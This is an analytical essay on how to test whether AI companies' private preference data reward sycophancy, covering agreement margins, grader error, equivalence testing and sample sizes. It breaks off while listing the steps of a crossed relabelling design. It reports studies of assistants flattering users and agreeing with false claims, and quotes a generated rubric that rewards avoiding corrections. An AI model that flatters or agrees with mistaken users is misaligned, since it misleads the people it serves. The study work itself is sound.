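# How to test for sycophancy in AI companies' private preference data

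## What the public data show and what stays private

Sycophancy in an AI assistant means agreeing, validating or praising when the facts or the situation call for correction or qualification. Much of the research on its causes concerns preference data, which AI companies use to train their assistants. These data record which AI response somebody judged better, or how somebody rated a response. A few collections are public, and studies of them suggest that raters sometimes favour the response that agrees with the user, even when the user is wrong. Outsiders cannot see production preference data, which companies use to train the models they deploy, so they cannot check whether the same is true there. The question gained practical importance in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back an update of its GPT-4o model after public complaints about sycophancy.

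### From comparisons to a trained assistant

According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), developers build an assistant in at least three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on curated pairs of an instruction and a good response. Human comparisons usually enter at the third stage, preference training.

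Suppose a rater reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks A. One choice like this is worth very little. With many thousands of them, a company can train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. The usual method treats the gap between two scores as a forecast of what the rater will do:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices. The company then has the assistant respond to new prompts, scores the responses with the reward model, and adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. This process is called reinforcement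 learning from human feedback. Some developers leave out the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs.

An assistant can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. Preference data record which response a rater chose, but usually not why. If raters pick the agreeable response slightly more often than its other qualities deserve, agreeable responses get slightly higher scores. The assistant is then trained repeatedly against those scores, on prompts that no rater saw.

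Sycophancy is hard to measure because agreement is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement and gives an example. A tenant writes that the landlord ignored black mould for six months, that the tenant's daughter now has breathing problems, and that the tenant is going to open several accounts and destroy the landlord's ratings online. Sympathy for the family and support for warning other renters are appropriate, but an assistant that treats the whole plan as merely sharing what happened has endorsed fake reviews. A better response keeps the sympathy, recommends one honest review with documentation, and mentions the housing authorities.

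Somebody has to judge the user's claim, as well as the response, to tell the two kinds of agreement apart. The judgment of the claim is called a validity label. In the scheme of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, "the Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid, "turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported, "remote work is more productive" is contested, and "my boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable. The scheme also has labels for claims that are valid, partly valid, or matters of faith and values.

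### The 2023 finding

The claim that models learn sycophancy from human preferences comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, studied the company's public HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers (raters hired through online labour platforms, usually without special expertise) chose between two responses.

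They drew 15,000 pairs at random from the helpfulness part of the dataset and asked GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, polite, funny or authoritative, and which agreed better with the beliefs, biases and preferences that the user stated or implied. They coded each answer as +1, 0 or −1, then used a Bayesian logistic regression to estimate how far each feature shifts the chance that the crowdworker preferred a response. The regression has the same form as the equation above, with a weighted sum of the features in place of the gap between scores. Before fitting it, they assumed that each weight was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive.

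The regression used a list of plain-English features and predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs held back for testing, close to the roughly 72% accuracy of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs had one of the largest effects. Truthfulness also raised that probability, though people citing the paper often leave this out. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and again with individual features hidden. Matching the user's beliefs remained among the strongest predictors throughout, although an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some runs.

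They write that the data "somewhat" reward such responses, which seems right. But the weight on agreement is hard to interpret, because the regression uses the same weight whether users are right or wrong. If most users in the sample were right, raters who like agreement with correct users but not with mistaken ones could still produce a positive weight. Including truthfulness as a separate feature removes only part of this problem, because a regression that simply adds up features cannot represent a preference for agreement that depends on whether the user is right.

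In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) study social sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of the user's self-image, in conversations where there may be no fact to get wrong. An assistant can do this by validating the user's feelings, hedging where clear guidance would help, accepting a doubtful premise, or taking the user's side in a quarrel, whichever side that is. They report that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary of the evidence, preferred responses in four datasets had significantly higher rates of social sycophancy than dispreferred ones, but the differences were small.

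Social-sycophancy scores also mix warranted and unwarranted behaviour. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) examined responses that told a poster on an advice forum that the poster was in the wrong. Among these, the total social-sycophancy score correlated at 0.64 with receptiveness, roughly the degree to which a response engages with the other person's view while disagreeing. A response that delivers an unwelcome verdict kindly therefore tends to score higher on sycophancy. Some of what Cheng and colleagues found in the preference datasets may be a preference for tact.

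### The 2026 re-analysis

Bhattacharjee and colleagues addressed this weakness by sorting the comparisons according to whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They did the work at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Three of them, Smitha Milli, Yasha Sheynin and Maximilian Nickel, also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best results in the study. That is no reason to dismiss the finding, since the team has published its code, but anyone commissioning a follow-up would want an outside group to repeat the work.

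The three datasets come from different settings. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is an open website where real users vote between two responses, usually from different models. Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, had annotators in five countries choose among four responses.

The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 graded instances: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled the validity of each claim and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The main result is the agreement margin, which is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agrees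 more with the user, minus the share in which it agrees less. The team split each four-way choice in Community Alignment into pairs, for a total of 32,891 pairs.

| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equally | Less | Agreement margin, all claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | +23.4% |
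| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Ties are the most common outcome in all three datasets. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time overall among both HH-RLHF's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's voters, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

The last column contradicts that impression. On invalid claims about morals or other people, where agreement is hardest to excuse, Arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable response, HH-RLHF crowdworkers favoured it only barely, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. On valid factual claims, all three margins were positive, as one would hope (+14.5% in HH-RLHF, +14.2% in Arena, +4.1% in Community Alignment). Much of the aggregate margin that had looked like a preference for flattery therefore comes from people preferring responses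 that confirm their correct statements.

The datasets differ again when conversations are grouped by their stakes. From low to high stakes, the margin rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. In Arena, the margin was −3.5% when users with an invalid claim had shown they were open to criticism, so a general fondness for being told one is right does not explain the +23.4%.

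The team also used a stricter yes-or-no measure, which records only whether a response agreed where it should have objected. Preferred responses had this fault slightly more often than rejected ones in HH-RLHF (by 2.3 points) and Chatbot Arena (2.0), and about equally often in Community Alignment (0.1). Preferred responses were also less likely to object to a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. A company that trained its assistant not to agree across the board would therefore lose its raters' correct preference for agreeing with users who are right.

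The figures for single types of claim are less reliable than the aggregates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare the three datasets on eight selected types of claim, but they give a margin only where a dataset had more than 100 comparisons of that type, and they leave out the individual counts. Even if the Arena figure of +23.4% came from only 100 pairs, half of them tied, it would exceed the sampling error of about 13 points in either direction. Distinguishing the −2.3% figure from zero would take more than 2,000 comparisons even with 70% ties, so "no clear preference" is a safer reading than "annotators penalised agreement".

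The grader matched human majority labels on 92% of 299 test items, and two other AI graders, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced the positive aggregate margin in all three datasets. But the three graders often disagreed about which response in a pair was more validating, with Cohen's kappa between 0.29 and 0.41 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). Grading errors of this kind partly cancel out over thousands of pairs but less so in a small group of comparisons, and the published re-check covers only the aggregate margins.

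Community Alignment is not uniformly reassuring either. Among its American annotators, the margin on invalid factual claims was +10.1%. This is thin evidence, since it comes from 375 comparisons, or roughly 125 original choices (each choice among four responses yields three pairs). But it agrees with the older finding, which the dataset as a whole seems to contradict.

Another objection is that sycophancy in the preference data may matter little for the finished assistant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the choices but did not train a model on them. Yang and colleagues tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sycophancy benchmarks at every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four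 of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began.

This is good evidence that preference data aren't the whole explanation, at least for small models with published recipes. A company that heavily optimizes a much larger model for its own users' ratings could get a different result, and nobody has published the stage-by-stage figures that would show whether this happens. Until someone does, whether the preference data favor sycophancy and whether the assistant is sycophantic need separate answers, because a company could have either without the other.

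### What companies train on

Public and private preference data have overlapped in one documented case. Sharma and colleagues disclosed in 2023 that the reward model for Claude 2 had trained partly on the same HH-RLHF data they analysed, with human judgments for helpfulness and AI judgments for harmlessness. We can't infer from this what mixture Anthropic uses now, still less what other companies use.

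Production preference data can come from at least four kinds of source, and each departs from crowdworker data in its own way.

Contracted specialists are the raters most like crowdworkers, since a company pays them to compare responses. They are doctors, programmers, lawyers and other professionals, and they usually write or receive prompts in their own field. The responses come from the company's recent models, so both may be fluent and their mistakes hard to spot. The instructions can run to many pages and may explicitly tell raters to mark down flattery. A cardiologist would probably mark down a response that goes along with a dangerous belief about heart drugs, where a crowdworker might see nothing wrong. But a cardiologist who writes prompts about cardiology will seldom assert something false by accident. Unless the instructions ask for planted errors, such data may contain very few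 comparisons in which the user is wrong, and a low aggregate margin would then be weak evidence of how the reward model scores responses to users who are wrong.

User ratings, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down in a product, are the opposite in nearly every respect. People ask about whatever they like, including their own quarrels, symptoms and business plans. The rater is the person who made the claim, so they have a stake in being right and often can't tell if they are wrong. They get no instructions beyond the button. Most users never press it, and those who do may be unusually pleased or unusually annoyed. Chatbot Arena is the most similar public dataset, and its +23.4% is a reason for concern. However, Arena voters visit a site for comparing models, while product users usually rate a single response. The agreement margin is calculated from pairs of responses, so it can't be computed from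 thumbs ratings without some way of matching them.

In a side-by-side product test, the company shows a user two responses to the user's own prompt and asks which is better. The prompts and raters are much like those for thumbs ratings, but each record compares two responses, as a crowdworker's does. The two responses may come from the same model or from successive versions of it, so they may differ in little except tone, whereas arena pairs usually come from different models and tend to differ in many ways at once. Tone may decide more of the choices when the substance is nearly the same, and users in the middle of a task may not stop to check facts, but both are untested guesses.

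The last kind has no human rater. An AI judge scores responses under a rubric, a set of written criteria, and can do so for any prompt and any number of responses. Human fatigue and vanity no longer affect the scores, but the wording of the rubric becomes decisive, and a flaw in it affects every score in the same direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed how such a flaw can arise by having Claude Opus write rubrics for agreeable-sounding values without any mention of sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

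They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under rubrics that emphasised each of 20 values, and again under rubrics that suppressed them. Emphasising a value increased inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, by 2.95 percentage points on average. The team had picked those values because they were likely to cause trouble. When they chose 20 values at random, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement for some and reduced it for others. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can increase inappropriate agreement, but not how often commercial rubrics do.

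The public data do not support even small adjustments for these differences, such as a slightly lower figure for specialists or a slightly higher one for users. The three datasets differ in prompts, responses, raters and instructions all at once, so no one can say which of these caused the gap between +23.4% and −2.3%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotation protocol puts people into different roles, with the Arena voter choosing a personal favourite and the Community Alignment annotator thinking about values. This is plausible, but their study was not built to test it.

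Knowing the mix of claims in a private dataset, which a company could count, would not be enough to predict the company's overall figure from public data. If a dataset went from nine valid factual claims for every invalid moral one to equal numbers of each, the overall figure would fall from about 13% to 9% with the margins found in HH-RLHF, but rise from about 15% to 19% with those found in Chatbot Arena. Predicting a company's figure also requires knowing how its own raters treat each type of claim, which is unknown. A critic therefore has no better grounds for assuming that those raters behave like Arena voters than the company has for assuming that they behave like the annotators of Community Alignment.

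## Defining the test before seeing the data

Measurement could settle whether a company's raters behave more like Arena voters or like the annotators of Community Alignment, but only if the company and its critics agree beforehand on what results would count as an answer. The hypothesis that "the public findings transfer" is too vague. If the margin on invalid claims is +2%, the company could call it reassuring and a critic could say it confirms the hypothesis, without either misreading the number.

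### One margin for each kind of claim

Take a comparison in which the user asserts something, and let a(R) be the agreement score of response R on the seven-step scale, with the steps numbered from 0 to 6 as agreement rises. Each comparison gets a value D:

D = +1 if a(preferred) > a(rejected)
D = 0 if a(preferred) = a(rejected)
D = −1 if a(preferred) < a(rejected)

The agreement margin M is the average of D, which equals p(more) − p(less), the two shares in the definition given earlier. The margin for a single validity label, M_v, is the average of D over the comparisons with that label. If s_v is the label's share of all claim-bearing comparisons, then

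M = Σ s_v × M_v

This formula shows why the overall margin can't serve as the test. Suppose 95% of the claims in two datasets are valid, with a margin of +14% in both. On the remaining 5%, which are invalid, the first dataset has a margin of −5% and the second +25%. The overall margins are 13.1% and 14.6%. This small gap is easy to miss, even though raters in the first dataset penalize agreement with mistaken users and raters in the second strongly reward it. The test therefore has to use the margin on invalid claims, with the margins for the other labels reported beside it.

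Real prompts often contain several claims (2.1 to 2.5 on average in the three public datasets), which complicates this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues classify each example by its least valid claim, so a prompt with three valid claims and one invalid claim counts as invalid. Their grader also labels each response by the claim it handled worst, so the two responses in a pair can be scored on different claims. I would have the plan set a stricter rule, which is to identify the invalid claim and score both responses on that claim alone.

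The test also needs a rule for ties. If t is the share of ties and w is the share of untied comparisons that the more agreeable response wins, then the margin is M = (1 − t)(2w − 1). With w at 60%, M is +12% when 40% of pairs tie and +6% when 70% do, although the raters favour agreement equally in both cases. A side-by-side test of two nearly identical responses will produce many ties, so its margin may be small for reasons that have little to do with the raters. M is still the right main measure because it captures how much the data as a whole favour agreement, but t and w should appear beside it in any results table.

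### Where a regression would give another answer

The alternative is a regression like the one Sharma and colleagues ran, here with four features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β₁ × agreement + β₂ × length + β₃ × tone + β₄ × correctness)

Each feature is A's value minus B's, and β₁ estimates how much agreement adds to A's chances of being preferred when the two responses are equally long, warm and correct. The margin doesn't adjust for these traits, so it also includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany agreement.

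The margin and β₁ can disagree in either direction. Suppose there are 1,000 untied comparisons on invalid claims, and raters pick the longer response 70% of the time and don't care about agreement. If the more agreeable response is longer in 600 comparisons, it wins 540, so the margin is +8% even though β₁ is zero. Now suppose raters have the same preference for length but would choose the agreeable response 60% of the time at equal length. Correcting someone usually takes more words than agreeing, so suppose the agreeable response is shorter in 700 comparisons. It then wins about 507, and the margin is only +1% despite the raters' real preference for agreement.

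When the user's factual claim is false, the regression should control for length and tone but not for correctness. A response that agrees with a false claim is incorrect because it agrees, so holding correctness fixed removes most of what the test is meant to measure. β₁ then depends on the few unusual pairs in which the more agreeable response is not also the less correct one. Sharma and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with two features, agreement with the user's stated beliefs and agreement with the user's implied beliefs. The two estimates were so hard to separate that the researchers reported only the combined effect.

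Logistic coefficients are also hard to compare between datasets. Careless raters shrink every coefficient towards zero, and adding or dropping a feature changes the other coefficients even when the features are unrelated. So I would make the margin the primary result and the regression secondary. If the margin is positive and β₁ is near zero, the raters are probably rewarding length or warmth, which is useful to know before anyone rewrites the rating instructions to discourage agreement.

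### Showing that two margins are close

The lack of a statistically significant difference between the production and public margins does not show that the public finding transfers, because a small study can miss a large difference. Suppose each dataset has 300 comparisons on invalid claims, with a public margin of +10% and a production margin of +2%. With the spread found in the public data, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −20 to +4 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a production margin 20 points below the public one.

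Psychologists make this error often. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found that almost all of the 108 articles using the words "no effect" in one journal relied on a non-significant result. His remedy comes from drug research, where a manufacturer may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but a study can rule out every difference large enough to matter, once someone has specified how large that is.

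The procedure is called two one-sided tests. Let d be the true difference between the production and public margins on invalid claims, and let δ be the tolerance. The analyst tests two hypotheses, that d is −δ or lower and that d is +δ or higher. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the margins are equivalent within δ. An analyst can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely between −δ and +δ. (It is a 90% interval because each of the two tests uses up 5% at one end.)

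The result then depends on the tolerance. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that the smallest change that matters to patients with lower back pain is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because that is where they begin to say they feel slightly better. Preference data has no equivalent, since nobody has published how many points of margin it takes to make a finished assistant noticeably more sycophantic. Lakens suggests that researchers without a substantive bound use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. That is reasonable for a psychologist with a fixed budget but a poor rule here, because whoever controls the sample could get a more generous tolerance by collecting less data.

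I use 5 points below, mainly because a much smaller figure would be hard to defend with current graders. In the re-check by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the HH-RLHF margin fell from +10.6% to +9.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and to +7.1% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Some of that spread comes from the graders covering different subsets of pairs. Still, HH-RLHF has a larger margin than Chatbot Arena with the default grader but a smaller one with Claude (+7.1% against +10.2%). A transfer study must at least use the same grader on both datasets.

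### A decision table

People hold three hypotheses about production data. The margin on invalid claims may be similar to the margin in public data, smaller but still positive, or absent or reversed. The Arena figure for invalid moral claims is a reason to add a fourth, that the margin is larger than in public data.

The outcomes "similar" and "absent" overlap unless the tolerance is small compared with the public margin. If the public margin is +4% and the tolerance is 5 points, a production margin of zero counts as both, and each side can say the result supports it. The public margin could be that small. The benchmark for transfer is HH-RLHF, because it is crowdworker data, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tabulate its margin on invalid claims only for subgroups: +3.4% for moral or interpersonal claims and +6.7% where the user was open to criticism. The first step is to run their published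 code on the public data and compute the margin for all invalid claims together.

The table below assumes this benchmark turns out to be at least +7%. It uses a tolerance of 5 points and treats any production margin under +2% as negligible. If more than one row fits, the first one applies. "Below 0", "above 0" and "includes 0" refer to 95% intervals, and the other conditions refer to 90% intervals.

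| Interval for production minus public | Interval for the production margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Entirely below +2% | Absent or reversed |
| Entirely within ±5 points | Any | Similar: the public finding transfers |
| Below 0 | Above 0 | Smaller but positive |
| Above 0 | Any | Larger than in public data |
| Below 0 | Includes 0 | Open: smaller than in public data, perhaps absent |
| Includes 0 and extends past ±5 points | Any | Open: too few comparisons, or too noisy a grader |

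The last two rows matter most in practice, because a company with a small or messy dataset will land there. Without them, the company would report its result in a press release as "we found no evidence of sycophancy in our preference data", which would be true but uninformative.

If the benchmark falls below +7%, the table needs narrower bounds. With a tolerance of 2 points and a negligible margin of 1, a benchmark of +3.4% would be enough, with a tradeoff described below. Otherwise, the study should drop the comparison with public data and estimate only the production margin on invalid claims, which is arguably what the public cares about.

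### How many comparisons it takes

D takes only three values, so its variance follows directly from the published shares:

Var(D) = p(more) + p(less) − M²

For HH-RLHF this is 0.355 + 0.249 − 0.106², or 0.59. For Chatbot Arena it is 0.284 + 0.198 − 0.086², or 0.47. I take HH-RLHF as the public dataset and the Arena variance as a stand-in for production data. With equal numbers n in the two datasets,

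n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (0.593 + 0.475) / δ²

where z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on how often the study may err. To detect a true difference of 5 points with 80% power (four times in five) and a 5% risk of a false alarm, they are 1.96 and 0.84. That gives 7.85 × 1.067 / 0.0025, or about 3,350 comparisons per dataset. For equivalence within 5 points, with the same power and the two margins truly equal, they are 1.645 and 1.28, and n is about 3,660.

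All of these comparisons must involve invalid claims, which are rare. In HH-RLHF, about 36% of examples contained a claim, if Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled the full 50,000. The share of claims in a production dataset that are invalid is unknown, but my guess is 5%. At those rates, 1.8% of raw comparisons would be usable, so getting 3,350 usable ones would take about 186,000 raw ones. An AI grader can screen them, so most of the cost would be computing. If 10% of claims were invalid, about 93,000 raw comparisons would be enough.

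| Aim (80% power) | Assumed truth | Comparisons on invalid claims | Raw comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 5-point difference | Margins differ by 5 points | 3,350 per dataset | 186,000 |
| Show equivalence within 5 points | Margins equal | 3,660 per dataset | 203,000 |
| Show equivalence within 5 points | Margins differ by 2 points | 7,330 per dataset | 407,000 |
| Show a production margin below +2% | Production margin is zero | 7,340, production only | 408,000 |
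| Show equivalence within 2 points | Margins equal | 22,850 per dataset | 1,270,000 |

The third row matters because the smaller equivalence figure, in the second row, holds only if the margins are truly identical, which nobody expects. With 3,660 comparisons per dataset, the 90% interval extends about 2.8 points either side of the estimate, so the study can declare equivalence only if the observed difference is under 2.2 points. If the true difference is 2 points, well within the tolerance, the chance of declaring equivalence is only slightly better than even.

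The variances above also pool all claims, and raters may split differently on invalid ones. Among Community Alignment's American annotators, ties made up 80% of comparisons on valid factual claims but only 52% on invalid ones, so the variance was 0.20 for valid claims and 0.48 for invalid claims. A planner who used Community Alignment's overall variance of 0.30 would collect too little data. The Arena figure looks about right, but a pilot of a few hundred invalid claims would give a better estimate than either.

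The public data can limit the test's precision, however much data the company supplies. If 5% of the 18,060 claim-bearing examples from HH-RLHF are invalid, that is about 900 examples, and sampling error in the benchmark alone would prevent a well-powered equivalence test with any tolerance under about 7.5 points. Whoever runs the study should first grade much more of HH-RLHF, which needs nobody's permission.

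All these figures further assume that comparisons are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes. Both assumptions are false.

### When the grader is wrong

Meta's grader is better validated than most. In the 299-item check, it matched the human majority on 275 items. In a second check, on 99 held-out items, it matched 92 (92.9%) of the labels that five experienced annotators and the authors had settled by discussion.

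In the first check, the grader flagged all 131 responses that the humans considered inappropriate agreement. Its only errors were flagging 24 of the 168 that they considered fine, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 85.7%. The human labels were also less reliable than the headline result suggests. The three annotators, all co-authors of the paper, finalised their labels after discussing conflicts, but one still flagged 110 responses and another 139.

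More importantly for a transfer test, both checks concern the yes-or-no measure, whereas the agreement margin depends on which of two responses agrees more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues publish no human check of that judgment, and any two of the three AI graders gave the same answer on only 54% to 61% of pairs. In most of its mistakes on the held-out items, the grader confused neighbouring steps of the scale, such as implicit and explicit validation. Those mistakes matter little for the yes-or-no flag, but they can easily turn a tie into a win.

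Random grader errors shrink the measured margin. Suppose the grader gets the direction right in 70% of truly untied pairs, labels 20% as ties and reverses 10%, and that its errors on true ties are split evenly between the two directions. The measured margin is then 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 times the true one, so +10% becomes +6%. If production responses are subtler and the grader gets 60% right and reverses 15%, the same true margin becomes +4.5%, and two identical groups of raters appear to differ.

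Systematic errors are worse because they can create a margin where none exists. Raters tend to like warm responses, and a grader may mistake warmth for agreement. If half of all pairs are truly tied on agreement, and the grader wrongly marks the preferred response as more agreeable in 10% of those pairs and less agreeable in 4%, the errors add 3 points to the overall margin.

I suspect the validity labels are the biggest danger, because invalid claims are so rare. If 5% of claims are invalid, and the grader catches 90% of them but also mislabels 3% of the others as invalid, then 39% of the claims labeled invalid are not invalid. If those mislabeled claims have the +14.5% margin that HH-RLHF shows on valid factual claims, and the true margin on invalid claims is zero, the measured margin on claims labeled invalid will be +5.6%. That margin is entirely due to labeling error, and it exceeds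 the tolerance.

Sharma and colleagues checked some of GPT-4's feature labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2, but they accepted some labeling errors because their dataset was large. A large dataset helps only with random error. If a grader systematically confuses warmth with agreement, adding more pairs won't correct the mistake. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) shows that studies using AI labels without correction found nonexistent effects 30% to 38% of the time, although their tests were meant to limit this to 5%.

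There are two ways to correct for this with human labels. One uses the grader's known error rates. For a yes-or-no label with true rate θ, sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀, the measured rate is

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives the corrected rate. With the figures from the 299 items, a true rate of 43.8% should appear as 51.8%, as it did. A gap between preferred and rejected responses shrinks by the factor q₁ + q₀ − 1, here 0.857, so the 2.3-point gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in HH-RLHF on their yes-or-no measure would really be 2.7 points.

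But that holds only if the grader errs equally often on preferred and rejected responses, and a comparison between datasets needs the same assumption across datasets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this kind of assumption can fail badly. In that study, AI judges marked two models' answers to biology exam questions. For one judge, the factor q₁ + q₀ − 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, the result in biology was a confident finding that the better model was worse. Applying error rates measured on HH-RLHF to a company's data would likewise assume that the grader's error rates are the same on both.

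The safer method is prediction-powered inference. Humans label a random subsample of the comparisons that the grader has scored, and the analyst adds the average discrepancy back to the grader's figure:

M = λ × (average grader D, unlabelled) + average of (human D − λ × grader D, labelled)

With λ = 1, if the grader's margin is +8% in the large pool and +8.5% in the subsample, where the human margin is +5%, the corrected margin is 8 + (5 − 8.5) = +4.5%. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ even if the grader is biased, and a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. The labelled and unlabelled comparisons must come from the same population, as *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) points out, so reviewers can't label whichever conversations are convenient. Reviewers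 must also check some conversations that the grader did not label invalid, sampled at a known rate, to find out what it missed.

The grader saves less human work than one might hope. Showing equivalence in the production data takes 3,660 comparisons. Suppose humans and the grader give the same D in 75% of pairs and opposite ones in 5%. Even with the best λ and a very large graded pool, the study would then need about 2,450 human labels. If they agree in only 60% of pairs, roughly as often as the AI graders agree with one another, it would need about 3,000. This fits with the results in *Large Language Model Hacking*. One correction method there kept false alarms at 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but when 1,000 were available, using the human labels alone gave the best balance of false alarms and missed effects. A serious study should budget for a few thousand human judgments per dataset,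 some by people who know the subject well enough to tell whether the user is wrong.

### Raters, users and slices

A specialist may contribute hundreds of comparisons to a company's dataset, and one who likes agreeable responses will favor them throughout. These comparisons therefore carry less information than the same number from different people. The usual adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comparisons per rater and ρ measures how alike one rater's choices are. If 61 raters supply 60 comparisons each and ρ is 0.05, the 3,660 comparisons carry as much information as about 930 independent ones. With two comparisons per rater, the same ρ would reduce the effective sample size by only 5%. Nobody has published ρ for agreement in preference data, so it has to be estimated from a pilot, but recruiting more raters will nearly always help more than collecting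 more comparisons from each.

The same problem arises when one user rates several responses in a conversation, and when each four-way choice in Community Alignment yields three pairs. The simplest remedy is to compute confidence intervals by resampling raters or users, keeping all of each person's data together. Fiedler separately resamples the human-labelled calibration set, so that uncertainty about the grader's errors also widens the interval. If many raters saw the same prompts, the intervals must also account for variation between prompts.

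Analysts may also be tempted to search the data for differences. Seven validity labels and five kinds of content make 35 slices, and splitting by stakes or by the user's openness would make more. If production and public data were identical in every slice, and the slices were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be 83%.

For Community Alignment's American subset, Bhattacharjee and colleagues list 16 slices with more than 100 comparisons each, with margins ranging from −14.2% (contested claims about the user's own character or abilities) to +12.1% (partly valid factual claims). A company could quote one of these figures and a critic the other. The −14.2% comes from 267 pairs, or 89 original choices, and if the three pairs from each choice are correlated, it may not be statistically distinguishable from zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rightly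 published the whole table, but a company under public pressure may publish only the row that suits it.

So the plan should name one primary slice, all invalid claims together, and apply the decision table only to that. Two or three secondary slices, such as invalid moral claims and invalid high-stakes claims, are reasonable with a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by the number of slices is crude but adequate. People can explore the rest freely if they call it exploration and test any findings on new data.

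### What to write down

A preregistration is a dated document, lodged where the company can't quietly edit it, that fixes these choices before anyone computes a production margin. It should contain the benchmark, the tolerance, the decision table and the sample size, and also the duller items that could change the answer later:

- which production data the study covers, by source and date, and how it samples them
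- the exact version of the grader and its prompt, with the order of the two responses randomised and the rater's choice hidden
- how to treat prompts with several claims, and failed grades
- how many comparisons humans will label, who the humans are, and how they settle disagreements
- when data collection stops, since checking repeatedly and stopping at a welcome result inflates the error rate

When Bhattacharjee's team tried to re-grade 30,823 pairs, they had usable results for only 24,254 from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 21,017 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, because some pairs were still ungraded and some output was unreadable. If grades fail more often on long or heated conversations, the missing pairs are the ones of most interest.

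Preregistration works less well inside a company than in a laboratory, because the data already exist and staff may have looked at them. An engineer who has seen that last quarter's margin was +6% can propose a tolerance that lets +6% pass. The best protection is to develop the plan on old data and run the test on comparisons collected after the plan's date. If that would take too long, the company should at least disclose which analyses its staff had already run, and an outsider should choose the tolerance.

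## Having the same comparisons judged again under different conditions

A company that runs this test may find that its margin on invalid claims is 8 points below the public one without learning why. Its prompts, responses, raters and instructions all differ from those behind HH-RLHF, and any of them could explain the gap. What the company should do next depends on the cause. If its specialists dislike flattery that crowdworkers reward, the good result does not extend to its thumbs ratings, which come from users. If its response pairs happen to be similar in tone, the margin could grow with the next model.

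Relabelling can separate these explanations. Researchers have the same response pairs judged again, either by different people or by similar people under different instructions. Because the pairs stay the same, a systematic change in the choices must come from the raters or the instructions.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every group of raters judges pairs from every source under every set of instructions. The study would run as follows:

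1. Researchers draw claim-bearing comparisons from a public dataset and from the company's production data. Most involve invalid claims, with the same mix of factual, moral and other claims from each source. Some valid claims go in as well, so that raters don't learn to expect a mistaken user.
2. An AI grader scores how far each response agrees with the user, and people check a sample of the scores.
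3. The researchers hide where each pair came from. They remove model names and dates, use one layout throughout, and randomise which response appears first.
4. They recruit crowdworkers, the company's contracted specialists, and independent experts in the subject of the claim.
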